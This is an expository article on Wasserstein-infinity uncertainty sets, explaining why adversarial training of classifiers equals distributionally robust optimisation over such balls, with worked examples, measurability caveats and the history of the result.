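# Wasserstein-infinity uncertainty sets for adversarial attacks and distributionally robust learning

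## What does it mean for a distribution to lie within a Wasserstein-infinity ball?

A Wasserstein-infinity ball of radius ε is the set of all probability distributions that one can make from a central distribution, usually that of some data, by moving no probability mass farther than ε. Researchers in optimisation and machine learning use these balls as uncertainty sets, which means they look for a decision or model that does well under the worst distribution in the ball. The main application in machine learning is the study of adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters a model's inputs to make it fail.

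### Classifiers, attacks and worst cases

A classifier maps an input, such as an image, to a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A loss function scores the classifier's output. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training usually uses a smoother surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right label. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the distribution of inputs and labels. For the zero-one loss, this is the error rate. The true distribution is unknown, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on a sample.

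A classifier with low risk can still fail on inputs very close to typical ones. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though a person would hardly notice how it differs from an ordinary one. Neural networks are very vulnerable to such examples. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) notes that allowing even very small changes to the input can completely ruin a network's accuracy. Such attacks also exist outside the laboratory. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists stickers that fool stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that evade face recognition and voice commands that people cannot hear.

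To make this precise, fix a distance $d$ between inputs and a budget ε. Given an input $x$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for the $x'$ within distance ε of $x$ that has the highest loss. If $P$ is the data distribution, $f$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss, the average of these worst values is the adversarial risk:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

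Adversarial training minimises this quantity on the training data instead of the ordinary average loss. In practice, an inner loop attacks the current model at each training example, and an outer loop adjusts the model to lower its loss on the attacked examples. The attacks are approximate because finding the exact worst input for a neural network is hard.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) grew out of a different worry. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field and start from decisions whose outcome depends on some random quantity, such as next month's demand. A planner who optimises for one estimated distribution tends to exploit the errors in the estimate. A planner who guards against the worst single outcome tends to be far too cautious. DRO sits between the two. It still averages over outcomes, but under the worst distribution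 in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\inf_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,Z)\big],$$

where θ is the decision, or the parameters of a model. The idea goes back at least to 1958, when Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Sets that fix only a few moments turn out to be very loose, since wildly different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Much later work therefore uses neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, whose radius the planner can shrink as data accumulate.

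Defining a neighbourhood of a distribution requires a distance between distributions, and the choice of distance determines which worst cases are possible. Machine learning researchers have taken an interest in the Wasserstein-infinity distance because, under fairly mild conditions, the worst-case risk over its ball equals the adversarial risk above.

### Moving mass

Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as two piles of sand of equal total weight. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other that specifies what share of the sand at each origin goes to each destination. Formally, a coupling γ of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of two random points $(X,X')$ such that $X$ on its own follows $P$ and $X'$ on its own follows $Q$.

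A transport map is a stricter kind of plan, a function $T$ that sends all the mass at $x$ to the single point $T(x)$. If all the mass of $P$ sits at 0, while $Q$ has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, no map turns $P$ into $Q$, because 0 can have only one destination, although a coupling can split the mass. (A map does turn $Q$ into $P$, by sending both points to 0.) This difference matters for training sets, which place a mass of 1/n on each of n examples. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Empirical Measures in ∞-Transportation Distance*, recall a theorem that if $P$ has a density, some transport map does as well as the best coupling at minimizing the longest distance that any mass travels.

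The familiar Wasserstein distances use an average as the measure of success instead. For a finite $p\ge 1$,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(X,X')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$. For $p=1$ this is the average distance that the mass travels under the cheapest plan. For $p=2$ it is a root-mean-square distance, so that one long trip counts for more than several short ones with the same total length. Raising $p$ further tilts the balance more and more towards the longest trips.

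### Three ways to define the distance

The Wasserstein-infinity distance is what remains when $p$ grows without bound:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\lim_{p\to\infty}W_p(P,Q).$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this limit exists and identify it. For any fixed coupling, the $p$-th-power average of the distances rises with $p$, by Jensen's inequality, and never exceeds the longest distance in the coupling. $W_p$ therefore also rises with $p$ and is bounded above. For a fixed coupling, the average tends to the longest distance, because if a share $m > 0$ of the mass travels at least a distance $D$, the average is at least $m^{1/p}D$, and $m^{1/p}$ tends to 1 however small $m$ is. The best coupling may change with $p$, and a compactness argument covers that case.

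The ceiling gives a direct definition, with no limit in it:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(X,X')\sim\gamma}\ d(X,X').$$

The essential supremum is the smallest number $t$ such that the distance exceeds $t$ with probability zero. It is a maximum that ignores events of probability zero. For distributions on finitely many points it is an ordinary maximum, and *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) describes $W_\infty$ as the longest distance that any mass moves, made as small as possible. If both distributions consist of $n$ equally weighted points, computing $W_\infty$ means pairing off the points of one with the points of the other so that the largest distance within a pair is as small as possible.

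There is also a definition with no couplings in it at all. Write $A^\delta$ for the set $A$ enlarged by δ, meaning all points within δ of $A$. Then

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf\big\{\delta\ge 0:\ P(A)\le Q(A^\delta)\ \text{ for every measurable set } A\big\}.$$

If no mass travels farther than δ, whatever $P$ had in $A$ must end up in $A^\delta$, so $Q$ has at least that much there. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If every region passes this test, some plan moves no mass farther than δ. For n equally weighted points on each side, this follows from Hall's marriage theorem, which guarantees a complete matching within distance δ whenever every group of k points on one side has at least k points within δ of it on the other. For general distributions, Kuhn and colleagues derive it from a duality result. The smallest amount of mass that a plan can move farther than δ equals the largest excess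 of $P(A)$ over $Q(A^\delta)$. If no region shows an excess, that amount is zero, so no mass has to go farther than δ.

The set condition is useful for proving that a distribution lies outside a ball, because a single region that violates it is enough. To prove that a distribution lies inside, one can construct a coupling that moves no mass farther than the ball's radius.

That last step assumes that some coupling attains the infimum in the definition of $W_\infty$, which an infimum does not guarantee. There could be plans whose longest moves are ε + 0.1, ε + 0.01, ε + 0.001 and so on, but no plan that achieves ε itself. The distance would then be ε, yet no attacker with budget ε could carry out the change. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, cites a theorem that a best coupling always exists. The reason is again compactness.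 A sequence of plans whose longest moves approach ε has a subsequence that converges to a limiting coupling. For any $t$ greater than ε, the plans eventually put no mass on pairs more than $t$ apart. The set of such pairs is open, so the limiting plan puts no mass there either. Since this holds for every $t$ above ε, the limiting plan moves no mass farther than ε.

$W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ holds exactly when some coupling $(X,X')$ of $P$ and $Q$ satisfies $d(X,X')\le\varepsilon$ with probability 1. The bound on the distance between the distributions therefore limits how far each point moves under that coupling. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) give this equivalence as the motivation for defining adversarial risk with $W_\infty$.

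The objective in $W_p$, once raised to the power $p$, is an average and therefore linear in the coupling, so minimising it is a linear programme. The objective in $W_\infty$ is the longest distance that any mass moves, which is not linear in the coupling. An optimal plan for $W_\infty$ can also be inefficient, because once the longest unavoidable move has fixed the value, the rest of the mass can move up to the same distance without changing it. *$L^\infty$ estimates in optimal mass transportation* (2015) accordingly points out that a piece of an optimal plan need not be optimal for the mass that it moves. Checking whether $Q$ lies in the ball of radius ε is simpler. It is an ordinary transport problem that minimises the amount of mass moved farther than ε, and $Q$ lies in the ball exactly when the minimum is zero.

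### Moving one per cent of the mass

Start with all the mass at 0 on the number line. Take 1% of it and move it to 10. Only one coupling exists here, since everything starts from the same place, so the distances need no optimisation:

$$W_1=0.01\times 10=0.1,\qquad W_2=\sqrt{0.01\times 10^2}=1,\qquad W_\infty=10.$$

In general, $W_p=10\times 0.01^{1/p}$, which rises towards 10 as $p$ grows. The table compares this change with two others made to the same starting point.

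| Distance | 1% of the mass moves to 10 | One millionth of the mass moves to 10 | All the mass moves to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| $W_2$ | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| $W_{10}$ | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $W_{100}$ | 9.5 | 8.7 | 1 |
| $W_\infty$ | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The three distances rank the two changes differently. Under $W_1$, moving 1% of the mass to 10 is a tenth as large a change as shifting the whole distribution by one unit. Under $W_2$, the two changes are equal. Under $W_\infty$, moving 1% of the mass to 10 is ten times as large a change as the shift, and moving only a millionth of the mass there would be just as large, because $W_\infty$ depends on how far mass moves and not on how much of it moves. The set condition gives the same answer. The altered distribution has some mass at the point 10, and the original has none within δ of that point until δ reaches 10, so the condition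 fails for any smaller δ, however little mass was moved.

As the travelling share shrinks to zero, the altered distribution approaches the original for most statistical purposes. The average of any bounded continuous function converges to its original value, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ converge to zero. However, $W_\infty$ stays at 10 as long as any mass travels, and is 0 only when none does. $W_\infty$ therefore does not give the weak topology, the usual notion of convergence for distributions. *$L^\infty$ estimates in optimal mass transportation* notes that this failure occurs in any space with more than one point.

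Whether this limit is a defect depends on the threat. A $W_\infty$ ball suits an attacker who may change every image a little but no image a lot. Unless its radius is very large, it is a poor description of data in which a clerk has misplaced the decimal point in one record in a thousand.

### The distance between two inputs

The definition of the ball depends on $d$, the distance between two individual inputs, and the theory leaves the choice of $d$ open. For images, researchers mostly treat the pixel values as a vector and use a norm of the difference. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels faintly. With the $\ell_1$ norm, it limits the sum of the absolute changes.

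These are very different permissions even when the number ε is the same. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows a change whose Euclidean length is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is 28 times what an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3 allows. (The infinity in $\ell_\infty$ has nothing to do with the infinity in $W_\infty$, incidentally. The one takes a maximum over the pixels of an image, the other a maximum over the mass of a distribution, and any norm on inputs can go with $W_\infty$.)

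All these norms are meant to keep the altered input "imperceptibly" close to the original, as Weigand and colleagues put it, though a norm can at best approximate what people notice.

### Keeping the labels fixed

Data for classification come in pairs $(x,y)$, and the distributions in the ball are distributions of such pairs. So one has to decide what it costs to change a label. The usual answer is that it costs infinitely much:

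$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}d(x,x') & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\ne y'.\end{cases}$$

Changing a label has infinite transport cost, so no transport plan within a ball of finite radius changes a label. The problem therefore splits by class. In Pydi and Jog's formulation, the adversary picks a new distribution of inputs for each label, within ε of the original distribution for that label, and the label frequencies stay the same. For example, if 70% of the images are labeled "cat" in the original distribution, that proportion is the same in every distribution in the ball.

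*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) already used this device to describe an adversary who can perturb only the features. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) justifies it by noting that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but adds that it is simply a modelling choice. The choice seems reasonable for small ε, but less so once ε is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into something that most people would read as an 8. It also leaves out mislabelled data.

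Many papers penalise the attacker for moving probability mass instead of imposing a fixed budget. The attacker picks a distribution $Q$ to maximise the expected loss under $Q$ minus the cost of transporting $P$ to $Q$. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) uses this form and recovers the familiar attacker with a "0–∞ cost", which is zero for moves of length up to ε and infinite for longer moves. The distributions with finite transport cost are then exactly the members of the $W_\infty$ ball. Kim and Kwon add a smooth version, in which moving a point from $x$ to $x'$ has cost $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^p$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the same limit that defines $W_\infty$, this cost tends to zero for moves shorter than ε and to infinity for longer ones.

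One of their examples shows how sharp the resulting boundary is. Three classes, each with a third of the mass, sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane. The distance is the $\ell_1$ norm and ε is 1. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin without changing their labels. A classifier then sees the same input with three different labels and can be right at most a third of the time. If the third class starts any further to the left, the adversary can no longer make it meet either of the others, and the lowest achievable error falls from two thirds to one third. The norm matters here too. In Euclidean distance, a tiny shift would leave the first and third classes only about 1.41 apart, so an adversary who can move each by 1 could still make them meet.

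### What is in the ball and what is not

Suppose, within one class, half the data sit at 0 and half at 10, and let ε be 1. These distributions are all in the ball:

- half the mass at 1 and half at 9, where each lump has shifted;
- a quarter at −1, a quarter at 1 and half at 10, where one lump has split;
- mass spread evenly over the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11.

Points can also merge if they start no more than 2ε apart. When ε = 1, for example, data at 0 and 2 can both move to 1. Any mixture of two distributions in the ball is also in the ball, because we can apply one transport plan to a fraction of the mass at each point and the other plan to the rest.

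A distribution with 51% of its mass at 0 and 49% at 10 is not in the ball. The extra 1% at 0 has to come from 10, so its $W_\infty$ distance from the original is 10. A distribution with even one millionth of its mass at 50 is also outside the ball. The cost rule for labels prevents any change in the proportions of the classes. Similarly, when groups of data within a class lie far apart, the adversary can reshape each group but cannot change their proportions. If the ball is centred on a training set of n examples, every distribution in it has all of its mass within ε of some example, and exactly 1/n of that mass comes from each example.

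### Wasserstein attacks on a single image

Some work on adversarial attacks uses a Wasserstein distance between individual images rather than between data distributions. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats an image as a distribution of brightness over pixel positions. The attacker must keep the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered brightness patterns within a given radius. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

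An image of six pixels illustrates the idea. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance but a very large one in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, since each pixel changes as much as it can. Making all the pixels greyer is a small change in $\ell_\infty$ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move halfway across the image. At radius 0.1, the Wasserstein attack cut a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, from 94.7% to 3%. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) later found that the original method of computing the attack was sometimes too crude, and extended such attacks to the much larger ImageNet dataset.

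Wong and colleagues' attack does not involve a distribution over data, and they themselves distinguish it from work that perturbs the data distribution. In a $W_\infty$ ball, the mass being moved is probability, and it moves between whole images. Wong and colleagues supply an unusual choice of $d$. Their attacker still perturbs each image separately within a fixed budget, and one could build a $W_\infty$ ball from their distance just as one could from a norm.

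## Why is attacking every input separately the same as attacking the distribution?

A pointwise adversary perturbs each input separately, by at most ε. A distributional adversary replaces the whole data distribution $P$ with another member $Q$ of the $W_\infty$ ball of radius ε around it. Against any fixed classifier $f$, and under mild conditions on the loss, the two can cause exactly the same expected loss:

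$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the quantity that distributionally robust optimisation minimises, and the right-hand side is the adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(f)$. Since the two sides are equal for every classifier, a classifier that minimises one also minimises the other. In this sense adversarial training is distributionally robust optimisation over a $W_\infty$ ball.

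The distributional adversary gains nothing from being able to split the mass at a point, merge mass from several points, and plan all the moves jointly. Expected loss is an average, so the loss from one piece of mass does not depend on where the others go. The limit ε also applies to each piece separately, so moving one piece the full distance does not reduce how far the others can move. The best joint plan therefore sends every piece to its own worst point within ε, which is what the pointwise adversary does.

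Both reasons are necessary. Suppose the adversary wanted to maximise the variance of the inputs, which is not an average of separate contributions. Then the best destination for a point would depend on the final mean, and therefore on where all the other points move.

### Three inputs on a line

This example ignores labels. The distribution has a third of its mass at each of 0, 1 and 2, the loss at $x$ is $x^2$, and ε is 0.5.

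| Input | Loss there | Worst point within 0.5 | Loss at the worst point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Average | 1.67 | | 2.92 |

The pointwise adversary raises the average loss from 1.67 to 2.92. The distributional adversary can match this by putting a third of the mass at each of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. This distribution lies in the ball because no mass has moved farther than 0.5.

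No other member of the ball can do better. In every member, one third of the mass started at 0 and is still within 0.5 of it, where the loss is at most 0.25. The same reasoning caps the loss on the other two thirds at 2.25 and 6.25, so the average loss is at most 2.92. Putting all the mass on 2.5 would give a loss of 6.25, but a third of that mass would have to come from 0, five times as far as the ball allows. Several members reach 2.92, since the mass from 0 can go left, go right or split between the two.

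### The proof in two steps

The general proof follows the example closely. Because no plan in the ball changes a label, we can treat one class at a time and then average over the classes. For a fixed class, let $\varphi(x)$ be the loss at $x$, and let $\varphi_\varepsilon(x)$ be the supremum of $\varphi$ over all points within ε of $x$.

The first step shows that no member of the ball beats the pointwise adversary. Take any $Q$ in the ball. It has a coupling $(X,X')$ with $P$ in which $d(X,X')\le\varepsilon$ with probability 1. So $X'$ is always one of the points that the pointwise adversary could have chosen for $X$, and $\varphi(X')\le\varphi_\varepsilon(X)$. Taking expectations gives

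$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X')]\le\mathbb{E}[\varphi_\varepsilon(X)]=\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\varepsilon].$$

The second step constructs a distribution in the ball whose expected loss is at least as high as the pointwise adversary's, up to an arbitrarily small error. For δ > 0 and each $x$, let $m(x)$ be a point within ε of $x$ whose loss is at least $\varphi_\varepsilon(x)-\delta$, which exists by the definition of a supremum. Moving all the mass at each $x$ to $m(x)$ gives a distribution $Q_\delta$. $Q_\delta$ lies in the ball because the coupling $(X,m(X))$ moves no mass farther than ε, and its expected loss is at least $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\varepsilon]-\delta$. Since δ is arbitrary, the supremum over the ball is at least $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\varepsilon]$. If every $x$ has a point within ε where the loss equals $\varphi_\varepsilon(x)$, the construction also works with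 δ = 0, so the ball contains a distribution that attains the worst case.

This argument is complete for a training set, because the second step involves only n choices. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) states that, in this case, the worst expected loss over the ball around n examples is the largest average loss that one can produce by moving each example by at most ε. A continuous distribution requires a choice at uncountably many points, and the choices must form a measurable function $m$, because otherwise "send the mass at $x$ to $m(x)$" does not define a probability distribution. Pydi and Jog obtain such a function from measurable selection theorems, which guarantee that one can choose near-optimal points measurably.

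Kuhn and colleagues take a different route, through duality. Instead of forbidding moves longer than ε, they charge for them. The adversary may send mass anywhere but pays λ for each unit of mass that travels farther than ε. For a given λ the adversary can then achieve at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\varphi(x')-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[d(x,x')>\varepsilon]\big\}\Big].$$

This expression is never less than the worst case over the ball, because distributions in the ball incur no penalty. As λ rises, the penalty for long moves outweighs any increase in loss they can produce, and the expression falls to $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_\varepsilon]$. For this argument, Kuhn and colleagues assume that the set of possible inputs is compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded) and that the loss is upper semi-continuous, a condition explained below.

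### Four definitions of the attacker

Before the work of Pydi and Jog, researchers had been using several definitions of adversarial risk without always checking that they agreed. Pydi and Jog compare four kinds of attacker, all with budget ε:

- The pointwise attacker gives the adversarial risk in its usual form, with a supremum at each input.
- A transport-map attacker picks one measurable function for each label, and the function sends every input to a single destination within ε.
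- A random-kernel attacker picks, for each input and label, a probability distribution over destinations within ε, and then draws the destination at random. Probabilists call such a rule a Markov kernel.
- A $W_\infty$ attacker picks any distribution in the ball.

Three of these sit in a natural order:

$$R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{kernel}}\le R_{\text{ball}}.$$

A transport map is a kernel that sends each starting point to a single destination, so an attacker using kernels can do at least as much damage as one using maps. Applying a kernel to the data produces a distribution in the ball, so the $W_\infty$ attacker can do at least as much damage as the kernel attacker. In Euclidean space the kernel and $W_\infty$ attackers can do equal damage, because every distribution in the ball has a coupling with the data distribution, and conditioning that coupling on the starting point gives a kernel.

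Maps and kernels are not interchangeable in the same way. A kernel can split the mass at a point and a map cannot, so the map attacker reaches fewer distributions. Its worst case is nevertheless just as bad, as the two-step proof shows. The first step gives $R_{\text{ball}}\le R_{\text{sup}}$, where $R_{\text{sup}}$ is the pointwise supremum. In the second step the near-worst distribution comes from a map, so $R_{\text{map}}\ge R_{\text{sup}}-\delta$. Putting everything together,

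$$R_{\text{sup}}-\delta\le R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{kernel}}\le R_{\text{ball}}\le R_{\text{sup}},$$

and letting δ go to zero leaves all four equal.

### Why a randomised attacker gains nothing

Randomizing therefore does not make an attacker stronger against a fixed classifier. If the attacker moves $x$ to a random point $X'$ within ε of $x$, the expected loss is an average of losses at allowed points, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, an attacker who moves the input 1 to either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability gets an average loss of 1.25, while one who always moves it to 1.5 gets 2.25. For the input 0, randomizing between 0.5 and −0.5 makes no difference because both points give the same loss.

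Practical attacks often use random numbers to search for a bad point when nobody can compute the worst one, for instance by starting the search from several random points. The attacker keeps the candidate with the highest loss, so the final attack still sends each input to a single destination.

The argument depends on the attacker choosing after the classifier is fixed. If the attacker must commit before the classifier is chosen, splitting mass can be worthwhile.

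### Where the mathematics needs care

For the zero-one loss the equality has a simple geometric form. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong within some class. An attacker can cause an error at $x$ exactly when some point of $A$ lies within ε of $x$. In other words, $x$ must lie in the enlarged set $A^\varepsilon$, the union of all closed balls of radius ε around points of $A$. The equality then reads

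$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}Q(A)=P(A^\varepsilon).$$

The probability $P(A^\varepsilon)$ may not exist. A probability measure is usually defined on Borel sets, the sets built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions and intersections. Pydi and Jog construct a Borel set in three-dimensional space whose enlargement is not Borel.

Their construction uses the known fact that some Borel sets $S$ in a flat square have a non-Borel projection onto one side. It takes a square with sides of length 2ε and bends it into half a cylinder of radius ε whose axis runs parallel to that side. Every point of the bent set is exactly ε from the point of the axis directly opposite it and farther than ε from all the others. Enlarging the bent set by ε therefore covers exactly the points of the axis that correspond to the projection. If the enlargement were Borel, its intersection with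 the axis would be Borel too, so the enlargement is not Borel.

One repair is to extend each probability distribution to the analytic sets, which are the continuous images of Borel sets. This extension is unique, and the enlargement of a Borel set is always analytic. In Euclidean space, another repair is to use Lebesgue measurable sets, a larger family than the Borel sets. Pydi and Jog prove that enlarging a Lebesgue measurable set $A$ by closed balls gives another Lebesgue measurable set. This is because the enlargement lies between the open set of points whose distance from $A$ is less than ε and the closed set of points whose distance is at most ε, and the difference between these two sets has zero volume.

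Some earlier work avoided the problem by using that closed set as the definition, since closed sets are always Borel. But this definition can count an attack as successful when no allowed perturbation reaches the set where the classifier is wrong, because the distance from a point to a set is an infimum that no point of the set need attain. Suppose the classifier is wrong on the interval $A=(0,1]$ and all the data lie at −ε. The distance from −ε to $A$ is exactly ε, so the closed definition counts every input as successfully attacked and gives an adversarial error of 1. But every point of $A$ is greater than 0 and therefore farther than ε from the data, so the true adversarial error is 0. If the data have a density, the two definitions give the same error, because they differ only on a set of zero volume.

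Upper semi-continuity matters when one wants a worst distribution and not just a worst value. A function is upper semi-continuous if, close enough to any point, its values exceed the value at that point by no more than any chosen positive amount. It may jump up at a single point but may not drop there. Suppose the loss is $x$ for inputs below 1 and 0 from 1 onwards, all the data sit at 0.5, and ε is 0.5. The attacker can move the data to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, bringing the loss ever closer to 1, but moving them to 1 brings the loss down to 0. Both sides of the central equality are 1, and no distribution in the ball attains it. If the loss at 1 were 1, the function would be upper semi-continuous and the attacker could attain the worst value by moving all the data to 1.

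The zero-one loss does not have this problem because it takes only two values, so if its supremum over a ball is 1, some point in the ball has loss 1. Pydi and Jog state the conditions below, in which the decision region is the set of inputs that a two-class classifier assigns to one of its labels.

| Loss | Condition | Definitions that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one, two classes | The decision region is Borel | Supremum, maps, ball |
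| Zero-one, two classes | The decision region is Lebesgue measurable, in Euclidean space | Supremum, ball |
| General | Upper semi-analytic in the input | Supremum, ball |
| General | Lebesgue measurable in the input, in Euclidean space | Supremum, ball |
| General | Upper semi-continuous in the input | All four |

A loss is upper semi-analytic if, for every threshold, the set of inputs whose loss exceeds it is analytic. Every Borel measurable loss qualifies. For Lebesgue measurable decision regions, Pydi and Jog use a theorem of Huber and Strassen from robust statistics. The theorem gives a worst distribution but no map that produces it, so the second row doesn't include maps.

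The third row can be strengthened. For upper semi-analytic losses, Pydi and Jog's proof uses a map to pick the near-worst points, so all four definitions already give the same value by the chain of inequalities above. Upper semi-continuity is needed only for a map that attains this value. Their statement about attainment seems slightly too broad, because it covers all complete, separable metric spaces while the proof treats closed balls as compact. Closed balls are compact in Euclidean space under any norm, but not in infinite-dimensional spaces, where even a continuous loss can lack a maximum on a closed ball.

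### What this means for neural networks

Almost none of these problems arise for an ordinary neural network. With the usual activation functions, the network's output is continuous in its input, and the cross-entropy loss is continuous in that output. The inputs are finite-dimensional vectors, so every closed ball in the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm is compact and contains a point of highest loss. All four definitions therefore agree, and a worst distribution exists. Under the zero-one loss, if ties between labels count as errors, the set of misclassified inputs is closed, and so is its enlargement. Measurability becomes a concern in theorems about all possible classifiers, including ones that no network would produce.

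In practice, there is also a gap between the worst attack and the attacks that people can compute. Any attack program that respects the budget defines a transport map, or a random kernel if it uses random numbers. The attacked data therefore follow a distribution in the ball, so their average loss is a lower bound on both sides of the equality. A network with low loss under one program may still have high loss under another distribution in the ball.

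### How the result came about

The finite version is older than adversarial training of neural networks. Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved it in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008). They attach a set $Z_i$ to each of n data points and let an adversary move point $i$ anywhere in $Z_i$. The average of the n separate suprema equals the largest expected loss over all distributions μ with

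$$\mu\Big(\bigcup_{i\in S}Z_i\Big)\ge\frac{|S|}{n}\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ of data points.}$$

If each $Z_i$ is the closed ball of radius ε around point $i$, this is the coupling-free definition of $W_\infty$ applied to a training set, although the name $W_\infty$ does not appear. In that case, the distributions are exactly the members of the $W_\infty$ ball.

The Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. They had found that it is equivalent to regression against an adversary who perturbs the features. They then treated this adversary as choosing a distribution, to give a new proof that the Lasso is consistent, meaning that its prediction error approaches the best that a linear rule can achieve as data accumulate. The adversary can choose a smoothed copy of the data, with each point spread evenly over a small box,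 so the worst-case loss is at least the loss on the smoothed data. As the sample grows and the boxes shrink slowly enough, the smoothed data converge to the true distribution, and the bound extends to the loss under that distribution.

In *A Distributional Interpretation of Robust Optimization*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) later extended the claim to every robust optimisation problem, which guards against the worst values of some uncertain quantities. They showed that a solution to any such problem also solves a distributionally robust problem, and they identified the corresponding set of distributions.

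The link to adversarial training came in 2017. Gao and colleagues stated the equality for training sets in a lemma, next to the corresponding formula for finite $p$. In the same year, Staib and Jegelka's short workshop paper, *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, stated it for any data distribution and explained that adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation. To prove one direction, they move each input to its worst point, which keeps the resulting distribution in the ball. They argue the other direction in a single sentence, saying that no point may move farther than ε anyway and that there is no reason to split mass. The idea is right, but it assumes that worst points exist and can be chosen measurably. Pydi and Jog supplied those conditions a few years later.

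Sources differ on who deserves credit for this result. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues with finding it first, for discrete distributions, and cite a 2024 version of the same work for the general case. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), a paper on poisoned training data, instead credits Staib and Jegelka, along with a later paper. Neither mentions the 2008 proposition when discussing the result, although the survey cites Xu and his co-authors for the link between $W_\infty$ sets and density estimation. Weigand and colleagues have since proved a version for pairs of inputs and labels, in which changing a label again has infinite cost.

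### What the equality is good for, and what it leaves open

Both sides of the equality are the same function of the classifier's parameters, so they have the same minimisers. Describing adversarial training as distributionally robust optimisation therefore doesn't by itself make the trained network more robust.

The distributional description can still make it easy to see why adversarial training helps against poisoned training data. *Better Safe Than Sorry* considers an attacker who moves each training input by at most ε so that a model trained on the result does badly on clean data. The poisoned distribution lies in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius ε around the clean one. Since the distance is symmetric, the clean distribution also lies in the ball around the poisoned one. A defender who trains adversarially on the poisoned data with the same ε minimises the worst loss over this second ball,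 so the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the clean data.

In the earlier example with three inputs, suppose the attacker leaves 0 unchanged and moves 1 to 0.5 and 2 to 1.5. The average loss on the poisoned data is 0.83, half the true value of 1.67. The adversarial risk on the poisoned data with ε = 0.5 is 1.75, which is above the true average loss. This guarantee depends on the defender knowing ε, and the bound is useful only if training can make it small.

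The equality also does not connect training data with new data. It holds separately for the ball around the training set and the ball around the true distribution, but it does not bound the gap between those two worst cases, which can be large in practice. Adversarially trained networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training data while it falls on unseen data. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that Wasserstein DRO has the same problem. They trace it to statistical error, the difference between a sample and the distribution behind it, which a Wasserstein set built for adversarial noise does not take into account. To cover that error, they enlarge the uncertainty set using a second kind of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also report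 that Wasserstein DRO generalises better to unseen adversarial examples than standard adversarial training does. That comparison makes sense only for finite $p$, because with $W_\infty$ the two methods have the same objective.

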